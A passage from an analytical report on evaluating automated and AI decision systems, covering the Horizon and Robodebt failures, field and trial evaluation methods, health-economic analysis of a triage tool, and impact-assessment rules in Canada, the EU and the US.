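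High accuracy would not have prevented this. Suppose, for illustration, that 12,000 branches close their accounts once a month and that 99.99% of those accounts are free of false shortfalls. The branches would still see about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. Each would be an inconvenience in an organization that investigates disputed figures and corrects them, but at the Post Office an honest person could go to prison over a single one.

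### Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income totals for longer periods, usually a year. When the scheme lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

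Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The yearly total of A$13,000 is correct, and so is the average of A$500 over 26 fortnights, but the student earned nothing while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all, even though the student owes nothing.

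The technical error was averaging, and it was easy to foresee because many people on benefits have irregular work. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had also checked cases with employers and other sources. Under Robodebt, the government largely dropped those checks and expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If someone didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the government used the averaged figure. It could then add a 10% penalty and pass the debt to private collectors. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year before the automated scheme, which could start that many in a week.

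The government had opportunities to stop the scheme. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts for the same reason, but the department did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court and the scheme continued. In a later class action, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

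Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Its 2023 report calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths. It also reported that the scheme saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million.

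Both institutions already tracked some outcomes. The Post Office recovered missing money, and the Australian government counted debts as savings. By those measures, a false debt was a success if somebody paid it. Measuring results instead of accuracy would therefore have helped only if someone had also recorded what happened to the people who paid.

### How far the evidence reaches

Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics, and Elish and Watkins studied one hospital. Sites that let observers in may be better run than others, and people may behave differently when watched. Observers also have to decide what to record and how to interpret it, so one could describe a phone call as an obstacle while another describes the same call as good teamwork. A study's sponsor matters in fieldwork, as it does in trials, although Google's researchers did publish findings that were awkward for Google.

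A small sample is enough for some claims but not others. Researchers can learn from one clinic that a slow connection can halt an eye-screening session, but not how often that happens across Thailand. Most fieldwork also has no comparison group, so it cannot estimate a system's net effect. For example, an observer can establish that nurses retook photographs, but not how many patients lost or kept their sight because of the system.

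Inquiries are also limited because governments set them up only after something has gone badly wrong. Many organizations have probably had accounting bugs, investigated complaints and repaid the money without any inquiry, so the Horizon and Robodebt reports cannot show how often making people disprove a computer's figure ends in disaster. Inquiries also rely on hindsight, which makes early warnings look clearer than they did at the time, and they come late. Britain's inquiry began about two decades after the first branches received Horizon, while the observers in Thailand got a harmful rule changed during the study.

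### Attempts to combine observation with large trials

Reva Schwartz, an AI evaluation researcher, recommends "thick description", an ethnographic method that records the context and meaning of what people do. She concedes in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens* that such methods have so far been hard to use on a large scale. She now directs the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. The forum is meant to solve that problem.

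*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan for thousands of people to carry out realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. The organizers would log whether participants used the output, overrode it or went back to their old way of working, and participants would describe in their own words what happened. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks to show how far automated testing differs from real use. Outside organizations would pay for trials of the uses they care about, and the university would keep control of methods and publication.

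*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a 2026 conference paper, proposes a six-stage procedure for planning such studies. Its example is a school considering a chatbot. Teachers and school leaders first say what worries them, such as over-reliance. Evaluators turn that worry into behaviour they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They then run a trial with teachers from different schools, analyse the results, report them in plain language and keep monitoring the classrooms. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) applies the first stage to an imagined rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. One question is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework.

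Neither project has yet produced results about an AI system. The school and the rail operator are illustrations, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page still described only plans in November 2026. FRAME also loses some of the benefits of fieldwork because its participants work through invented scenarios and it does not use organizations' internal data. A remote panel would not have discovered that Thai clinics were too bright for the camera unless the designers already knew to include the lighting in the scenarios. Schwartz and colleagues include field tests and long-term studies among their methods, but acknowledge that these are slower and more expensive than automated testing.

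An earlier project at NIST, the American standards agency, does have results, though only for everyday tasks. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot that tested seven applications from five organizations. Testers sent each application a fixed list of prompts, tried to make it break its rules, and had people use it in a fairly natural way. Staff then annotated 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives scores for three examples, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

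| Task | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break the rules | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. Within each row, the fixed prompts made the trip planner and the TV application look safer than they did in ordinary use, and the meal planner look much riskier. There were only eight fixed prompts for meals, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", so a few bad answers could account for the high score. The pilot also did not measure outcomes. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but did not find out whether anyone cooked it or became ill. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for others who want to plan similar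 evaluations.

A hospital group could combine the two methods without new infrastructure. Before a trial of a triage tool in 20 emergency departments, for example, it could try the tool in two others and place an observer in each for a month. The observers might find, as at Duke, that somebody has to make a phone call for every alert. The group could then record the number and length of those calls during the trial and learn how much nursing time the tool takes across all 20 departments.

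## Economic evaluation

Suppose the trial in 20 emergency departments finds that a triage tool saves ten lives a year and takes 15,000 hours of nurses' time. The hospital group still has to decide whether to keep the tool, because the nurses could use those hours for other work. An economic evaluation puts the lives and the hours on a common scale and compares the tool with the best other use of the money. Evaluators also have to state whose gains and losses they count, since a tool that is good value for a hospital can be poor value for whoever pays for the care.

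### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which let them combine deaths, disability and pain in one total. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Someone who lives ten years at a weight of 0.7 has seven QALYs. Faster stroke treatment that raised the weight to 0.8 over those ten years would add one QALY, which counts the same as an extra year in full health for somebody else.

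The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the price of each extra QALY when a buyer moves from one option to another:

ICER = (cost of new option − cost of old option) / (QALYs with new option − QALYs with old option)

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2026) compares this ratio with a threshold when it advises the National Health Service on new medicines and technology. Since April 2026 the threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

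This invented example compares two triage tools for a department with 50,000 visits a year. Neither tool changes the number of false alarms, and each extra critically ill patient caught gains 0.1 QALYs on average.

| | Nurses alone | Basic tool | Premium tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients caught (of 1,500) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| Extra cost per year | – | £300,000 | £700,000 |
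| QALYs gained per year | – | 20 | 25 |
| Cost per QALY, compared with nurses alone | – | £15,000 | £28,000 |
| Cost per QALY, compared with the basic tool | – | – | £80,000 |

The premium tool is the worse purchase, even though it is more accurate and its seller could truthfully advertise a cost per QALY within NICE's range. The basic tool would provide 20 of the premium tool's 25 QALYs. The other five cost £400,000, which the health service could use to gain about 13 QALYs elsewhere at £30,000 each.

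This reasoning depends on the threshold being close to what the health service pays to produce a QALY elsewhere. If other services can produce one for £15,000, buying one for £30,000 takes more health from other patients than it provides. The threshold also serves other purposes. The government decided on the latest increase, which NICE said was meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy.

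Accuracy and value also conflict in a model of China's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* simulated 251,535 people with diabetes over 30 years and tried 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for one AI system. The most accurate setting had 93.3% sensitivity and 87.7% specificity, while the most cost-effective setting had 96.3% sensitivity and 80.4% specificity. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the cost-effective setting finds three more of them but also refers about 66 more healthy people. That can still be worthwhile, because a missed case may lead to years of lost sight, while a needless referral usually means an extra appointment.

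The economic calculation only works if people who get a referral go to the appointment. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of 18 evaluations, discusses assumptions about follow-up as a main concern. In Thailand, the long journey to a specialist was an obstacle to follow-up.

### What TriageGO was worth to a hospital

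Levin and colleagues conducted the most detailed economic study of a triage tool, combining the visits from the before-and-after study of TriageGO with the hospitals' billing records. In the 180 days after each of three departments introduced the tool, visits rose by 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and revenue rose by $15.4 million.

The researchers measured revenue but had to estimate costs. Based on national figures, they assumed that the departments had originally kept 5.8% of their revenue as operating margin, which put the cost of an average visit at about $1,600. They then calculated the later costs in two ways.

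The first method, hospital accounting, treats 70% of costs as fixed, because a department pays for its building, equipment and standing staff however many patients arrive. Another 20% goes on supplies and drugs and rises with the number of visits. The last 10% is labour that managers can adjust, such as overtime and contract nurses. The second method, which Levin and colleagues call the public-policy perspective, assumes that every visit costs the same on average, so total costs rise in proportion to visits.

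| Millions of dollars | Before | After, hospital accounting | After, public-policy accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 138.3 | 153.7 | 153.7 |
| Costs | 130.3 | 133.2 | 144.8 |
| Operating margin | 8.0 | 20.6 | 8.9 |
| Gain in margin | – | 12.6 | 0.9 |

The $0.9 million gain follows from the assumption, since it is 5.8% of the extra $15.4 million. Revenue per visit rose from $1,698 to $1,722, and the published costs rise with it. If the cost per visit had stayed the same, as the method describes, the gain would have been about $3.0 million.

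The right method depends on the period being evaluated. A department that sees more patients this month with the same staff and rooms keeps most of the extra revenue. If visits keep rising for years, the hospital will have to hire another shift and build more rooms, so its "fixed" costs will rise too. Hospital accounting therefore suits next year's budget, while the public-policy method gives a closer estimate of what a region should expect over a decade.

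Levin and colleagues also calculated break-even prices, the most a hospital could pay for a tool without losing money. For a tool that makes a crowded department 5% more efficient, the break-even price is $66.02 per visit under hospital accounting and $4.69 under public-policy accounting. An extra visit leaves nearly $1,380 under hospital accounting (about $1,698 in revenue minus about $320 in supplies and drugs) and $98 under public-policy accounting. Five of every 105 visits are extra, so spreading these gains over all visits gives roughly $66 or $4.69 per visit.

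A department with no unmet demand gains much less. The break-even price under hospital accounting drops to $8.00, and the hospital breaks even at that price only if managers cut overtime and contract labour. Under public-policy accounting, such a department loses money at any price.

The $12.6 million estimate assumes that TriageGO caused all of the extra visits, which the study's own figures don't support. After adjustment, the clinical study attributed a 5% reduction in length of stay to the tool. In the economic model, a 5% gain in efficiency allows about 5% more visits, not 9.6%. Multiplying the break-even price of $66.02 by the roughly 85,500 visits in that scenario gives a gain of about $5.6 million, less than half the original estimate. This lower figure still relies on the before-and-after comparison, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining bias in that comparison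 carries over to their financial estimates.

Both methods count only money to the hospital. Insurers and patients paid the extra $15.4 million, and if some of those patients would otherwise have gone to another hospital, that hospital lost the revenue. Neither method counts patients' health, so a tool that saved lives without speeding up the department would appear worthless, and one that sent seriously ill people home too soon could appear profitable. The researchers say they did not model the patient's perspective, but note that earlier studies link shorter stays to better health.

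Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells TriageGO, funded the study. Four of its eight authors have worked for Danaher companies, including Levin, who is also entitled to royalties. The researchers conclude that public-policy accounting "substantially underestimates" the tool's value to a hospital and may discourage hospitals from adopting useful technology. This is a fair point about hospital budgets, but it doesn't show that the public gets good value. The researchers wrote no analysis plan in advance, but they published the model as a spreadsheet, so a hospital can replace their assumptions with its own.

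### Better predictions or more capacity

An emergency department that can afford a triage tool could spend the same money on nurses. Perdomo, who also worked on the study of Wisconsin's schools, compares the two kinds of spending mathematically. The model of Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a programme that can help only a share α of the population and uses predictions to choose whom. The benefit of help varies from person to person along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predictions explain a share γ² of that variation. The total benefit per head of population is

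V = αμ + γσ × φ(z)

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share α of people above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The first term is what the programme would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what prediction adds.

Suppose a school district has 10,000 pupils and can tutor 200 of them. Tutoring raises a pupil's test score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the district's model explains 4% of the variation in that gain. Perdomo's formula gives a total gain of 394 points. Tutoring 100 more pupils would raise the total to 572. To reach that total with only 200 places, the district would need a model that explained about 15% of the variation.

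The "prediction-access ratio" is the gain from a small increase in α divided by the gain from an equal increase in γ. For programmes that reach less than 5% of people, it is roughly γ/α, or higher if help benefits the average person. Adding capacity is the better investment if it costs less than γ/α times as much as the equivalent improvement in prediction. In the school district, γ is 0.2 and α is 0.02, so the ratio is at least around 10. Improving prediction is the better investment if the model explains almost nothing, if the programme already reaches many of the people it could help, or if new places are very expensive compared with new data.

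These results assume that most people would benefit from the help, so they don't apply to interventions such as invasive medical tests, where prediction also protects people from harm. They also assume that the planner knows the costs and can predict how much each person would benefit, which requires causal evidence.

Many public programmes aim to reach the people in the worst situation, even if others would benefit more. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) measure success by the share of those people whom an agency finds. They find that small improvements in a model help most when it explains almost none of the variation in people's situations, or when it explains nearly all of it and the agency has just enough capacity for everyone in need. If the model explains from 15% to 85% of the variation and capacity is no greater than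 need, one more percentage point of capacity finds at least as many people as one more point of explained variation. As before, a planner has to weigh these gains against the costs.

One study of 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany used a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. About 15% of jobseekers remained unemployed for more than a year. Using the model, an employment office that could screen a quarter of all jobseekers would find 56% of this group, and it would have to screen about 40% to find 75%. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did between 1% and 8% worse than the full model. An office could therefore compare the cost of the more complicated model with the cost of screening a few more people.

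The share of people found is sensitivity, so this analysis assumes that everyone the office finds gets useful help and that screening the wrong person does no harm. The model also doesn't fit an emergency department well, because all the patients there are waiting for the same doctors, and giving priority to more of them reduces the benefit to each. Adding capacity there means adding staff or beds, and in the queueing models a second radiologist helped a busy department more than the software did.

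Programmes can also direct help to whole groups, such as schools or neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarizes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Wisconsin's segregated schools fit that result, since directing help to the worst-off schools would have done about as well as scoring each pupil. But a study of help for tenants at risk of eviction found that choosing individual households worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

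Better predictions can also take longer to make. A nurse who waits for blood results will rate a patient more accurately, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models this trade-off for a programme that watches people over several periods before deciding whom to help. Waiting can lower total welfare even though the predictions improve, particularly when inequality is high, because the people in greatest need are already easy to identify and lose the most from delay. A large budget also favours acting early.

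### When shorter waits bring in more patients

Some of a tool's effects appear only over time or across a whole city. In the earlier example, one doctor spends ten minutes on each patient and is busy 80% of the time, so patients wait 40 minutes on average. If a tool cuts the time per patient by 5%, the wait falls to 30 minutes. But people who used to go elsewhere or stay at home may hear that the department has become faster. If enough of them come to make the doctor as busy as before, the wait rises to 38 minutes.

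By then, most of the tool's benefit comes from treating about 5% more patients. That is a large gain if they include people with chest pain who would otherwise have stayed at home, but it could be a loss if most have sore throats that a family doctor could treat for much less. In hospital accounts, both kinds of patient count as extra revenue. Levin and colleagues assume that new patients fill all the capacity a tool frees in a crowded emergency department, and they consider most American departments crowded. However, they did not find out where the additional 7,795 visits came from.

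Some evidence suggests unmet demand even among people who have already arrived at the emergency department. In studies of tele-triage, in which a clinician assesses patients remotely, Ashour and El-Banna found reports that the share of patients who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. In a department with 50,000 visits a year, that drop would mean 1,000 to 4,000 more patients to treat each year.

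A trial that assigns clinicians within one department would miss changes in demand, as it would any other effect on a shared queue. A study of the first hospital in a city to buy a tool could overestimate the benefit, since some of the hospital's new patients would come from neighbouring hospitals, and hospitals couldn't all gain patients from each other if they all bought the tool. To measure the effect on the city, researchers would have to count visits at all of its hospitals, or assign whole cities to use the tool or not.

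### Giving some people's gains more weight

A plain sum of QALYs gives a year of healthy life the same value whoever gets it. Some economists use distributional weights, which multiply the gains of poorer or sicker people by a number greater than one. Suppose a hospital can afford either a triage tool or more interpreters. The tool would gain 10 QALYs for well-off patients and 2 for poor ones, and the interpreters would gain 6 and 4. Without weights, the tool has the higher total, 12 to 10. If the hospital counts poor patients' gains double, the options tie at 14, and with any higher weight the interpreters have the higher total.

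Health services already pay more for the same health gain in some cases. NICE can accept a higher price for treatments of diseases that involve significant health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. For ultra-rare diseases it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients.

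Weights can also change whether a programme should spend money on prediction or capacity. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates cash payments to poor households using a survey of 4,694 households in Ethiopia. The planner can pay more households, at $100 each, or collect data on more households to identify the poorest, at $13 each. The simulation starts with a typical programme that has data on 20% of households and pays 5%. If the aim is only to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme already divides its budget well, and the planner should expand payments and data collection together.

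The researchers then used a formula in which money is worth more to poorer households, and the conclusion changed. The planner should now spend much of the initial budget on data. Economists commonly use settings from 2 to 4 in this formula. The researchers chose 3, which makes a small payment worth eight times as much to a household that lives on half as much as another. A setting of 2 would make it worth four times as much, and a setting of 4 sixteen times.

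A range that wide supports the main objection to weights, that choosing them is a political decision that looks technical. Voters would notice if a minister announced that poor patients' lives counted double, but few would notice an analyst changing a weight from 2 to 3. An analyst who favours one option could also try different weights until it ranks first.

Unweighted sums hide political choices too. Counting the households below the poverty line gives the same weight to a family just under the line as to one that is starving, and no weight to a family just above it. TriageGO's operating margin gives more weight to patients whose insurers pay hospitals more for the same care. Leaving out explicit weights therefore doesn't make an evaluation neutral, but this doesn't settle who should choose the weights. An analyst can report the results for each group, along with the weight at which the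 decision changes, and leave the choice to people who answer to the public. In the hospital example, the board would only have to decide whether a poor patient's gain should count more than twice as much as a well-off patient's.

### The quality of published evaluations

Readers can check such choices only if researchers report them. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) presents CHEERS-AI, a checklist for economic evaluations of health AI developed through three rounds of expert surveys. Of its 38 items, 28 come from an existing checklist for all health evaluations and cover, for example, whose perspective the study takes and how effects differ between groups of people. The ten new items cover details such as whether users can overrule the software, how its output is supposed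 to improve health, and how the patients in the evaluation differ from those in the training data.

Elvidge and colleagues tried the checklist on nine published evaluations and found five items that none had reported adequately. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still be weak. Levin and colleagues followed the general version, which lets readers see what their study leaves out.

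Reviews of the wider literature have found the same gaps. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, examined 117 evaluations, 63% of which assessed tools at an early stage of development. Most of the evaluations reported that AI saved money or was cost-effective, but only 28% included the cost of implementing the software and 57% the cost of running it. Implementation can cost more than running the software. At Penda's clinics, for example, an evaluation that counted only the four cents per patient spent on the model would miss the cost of coaching clinicians to act on its alerts.

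*A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) applied a stricter test to 98 evaluations and found that 36% clearly favoured the AI. Among the 51 high-quality evaluations, 44% did, so the positive results don't come mainly from poor studies. But the review found no support yet for claims that AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year.

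Few of these results come from measuring costs and health after a hospital bought the software. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* found that few studies had checked their modelled estimates against actual use. The economic findings on emergency triage that Ashour and El-Banna reviewed were all projections that depended on the researchers' assumptions.

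## Impact assessment before deployment

Most economic evaluations of medical AI are projections, because buyers have to decide before a system has had any effects to measure. An impact assessment is a systematic and, ideally, public way to make such forecasts. A project's planners describe it, compare it with alternatives, including doing nothing, and forecast its effects on each group. They then consult those groups, publish the results and revise them as they learn more.

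### Origins in environmental law

Impact assessment comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. While Congress was working on the law, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell advised senators that a declaration of environmental policy would change little without an "action-forcing" provision. The Act therefore requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement covering the expected effects and the alternatives before any major action that significantly affects the environment, such as building a dam. Most countries have since adopted similar laws.

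The Act controls how agencies decide but leaves the decision to them. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may go ahead with a project even if it predicts serious damage. The Act also doesn't require agencies to check whether their forecasts came true. The White House office that oversees it reported in 2020 that the statements took four and a half years on average and that final versions averaged 661 pages.

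Andrew Selbst, who later co-wrote the paper on the five traps, proposed in 2017 that police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements" modelled on environmental impact statements. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the proposal to all public agencies in 2018. Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for federal departments the following year.

### Assessing a triage tool

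A hospital considering buying a triage tool should describe the work around the software as well as the software itself, including who enters the vital signs, what the nurse sees on the screen and where patients at each level go next. Alternatives to the tool might include a second triage nurse at the busiest hours, or more standing protocols like the rapid electrocardiogram in the Californian hospitals. The hospital should also forecast what will happen if it does nothing. If visits are rising by 3% a year, waits will get longer without the tool, so a comparison with today's waits would make the tool look worse than it is.

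An accuracy test covers only the patients whom the tool rates, and counts each of them as right or wrong. The assessment has to consider other people too, and other effects on the same patients. The figures here are invented:

| People affected | What could happen | A forecast the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the tool moves down | They wait longer and get worse unnoticed | Their median wait rises by five minutes at most |
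| People who leave before seeing a doctor | More leave if a low rating means a long wait | The share who leave stays below 3% |
| Patients who need an interpreter | Short notes give the tool less information | Undertriage is no more common than among others |
| Ambulance crews | They wait to hand over patients if others fill the beds | Average handover time does not rise |
| Triage nurses | They type more and get less practice at unaided rating | The tool adds under 30 seconds per patient |

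Consultation can correct the forecasts before anyone relies on them. Nurses might point out that on night shifts they often enter vital signs an hour late, so the tool would be rating patients on old data. The hospital would then publish the table, compare its forecasts after three months with what had actually happened, and revise it whenever the supplier changed the software.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

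Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment before they use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that scores risk and mitigation separately. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77. Questions about data are worth the most risk points (55), slightly more than questions about the effects on people (52). If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

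The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level triggers. The table uses its 2023 text:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
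| Who must approve the system | Nobody further | Nobody further | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department might want to sort applications for disability benefits by urgency. If its system scores 92 risk points, or 54%, it is at level III and a person must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, which puts the system at level II and allows the software to decide alone. Consultation and good record-keeping can therefore remove the requirement for human judgment, even though the applicants are the same.

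Another weakness of the instructions is that they tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that has never studied how its system affects disabled people could therefore get a lower level than one that has looked and found a problem.

Canada requires departments to forecast a system's effects and then monitor its outcomes. The forecast consists of ratings, such as how severe and how reversible an effect would be, and doesn't estimate how many people will gain or lose. Departments must also publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives, but they don't have to compare its results with what would have happened without it.

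The rules have changed several times. In 2022, departments still did not have to justify adopting AI in terms of a programme's needs, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that questions about the reasons for automation were added in 2023, and that requirements for testing, monitoring and senior accountability were strengthened in June 2025. The directive covers only federal institutions, and Canada's provinces run most hospitals, so a triage tool would usually fall outside it. But anyone may use the questionnaire, because the government publishes it under an open licence.

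### The European Union's fundamental-rights assessment

The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the "high-risk" systems listed in its Annex III. Banks and insurers must do the same for software that scores people's credit or prices their life and health insurance. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96* counts healthcare as a public service, so private hospitals can have this duty too.

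The duty was to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed it to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things that the assessment must contain:

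- how the organization will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organization sends the results to a regulator, and public authorities also put a summary in an EU database.

The assessment forecasts only harm. Article 27 doesn't require it to cover benefits, alternatives or the size of any effect. The organization must update the assessment if something in it changes, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the forecast came true. Other parts of the Act require suppliers to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, though a general five-minute rise in waiting times would be unlikely to count as one.

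It is also unclear which triage tools need this assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that software which prioritizes emergency patients "without performing clinical assessment" is high-risk under Annex III. A tool that predicts which patients will need intensive care would probably qualify as a medical device, which the Act classifies as high-risk by a separate route. The draft says that Annex III applies where the medical-device route does not, and Article 27 covers only Annex III systems. On that reading, a hospital would have to assess a tool that only sorts the queue but not one that predicts the need for intensive care. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) instead reads the draft as applying both routes at once. The guidelines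 are not binding, so a court may have to settle the question.

### Memo M-25-21 and US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output could significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. The memo would therefore cover a triage tool in a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not the same tool in a private hospital.

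Agencies must test such a system under realistic conditions before they use it. They must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. Once the system is running, they must monitor its performance and any harmful effects. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work.

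The memo thus requires a forecast that includes benefits, which the EU's rule leaves out, and some measurement afterwards. But a test under real conditions can still measure only outputs. An agency could run a triage tool silently on a month of real patients, report its sensitivity and satisfy the testing requirement without learning whether anybody's care would change. The Federation of American Scientists also says the memo leaves agencies so much discretion that they are likely to apply it inconsistently.

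### Using laws that already exist

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that the United States doesn't need a new statute to judge federal AI by its results. They begin with a law school that was about to buy an AI product under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. If a federal agency had been buying a high-impact system, they argue, such a clause would have conflicted with M-25-21 and a companion memo on buying AI. They also point to three older bodies of law that call for evaluation more broadly:

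- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against them and explain shortfalls.
- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to list the questions they most need to answer and plan studies to answer them. Ho and colleagues would treat every high-impact AI system as a presumptive subject for such a study.
- Procurement law lets the government inspect and test what it buys, demand a trial version first and make the supplier prove that the product meets agreed standards.

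They propose performance measures for every AI project, continuous quality checks for riskier ones, and a randomized pilot for the most important. They describe a Colorado trial of an AI assistant for staff who handle unemployment claims. Staff liked the assistant, and results were better than in the historical record, but it did not save time compared with a control group. Without that control group, the state might have concluded that the software was making its staff faster.

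However, much of their own evidence shows agencies meeting these laws on paper. US Customs and Border Protection's system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo beat its target on every reported measure, including time online and the value of drugs seized, but none of the measures counted false alarms. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023 and took 218, so it set its 2025 target at 215. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affect people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 does not mention AI.

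Ho and colleagues name independence and resources as the main obstacles. Agencies choose their own measures, and suppliers often test their own products. They cite an experiment on auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

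Agencies also have few resources for evaluation. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Department of Labor planned 26 evaluations for 2023–2024 and two for 2026. A small federal office that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. Ho and colleagues suggest that foundations pay for an independent institute, modelled on one that has run randomized trials of social programmes since the 1970s. This would help with both obstacles, although the institute would still need agencies to give it access.

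Their case that the legal authority exists is convincing. It also implies that a lack of authority was never the main problem, so a new statute without money or independent evaluators would probably achieve little. Another weakness of M-25-21 is that any president can withdraw it.

### Compliance in practice

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't cover whether the software picks good employees.

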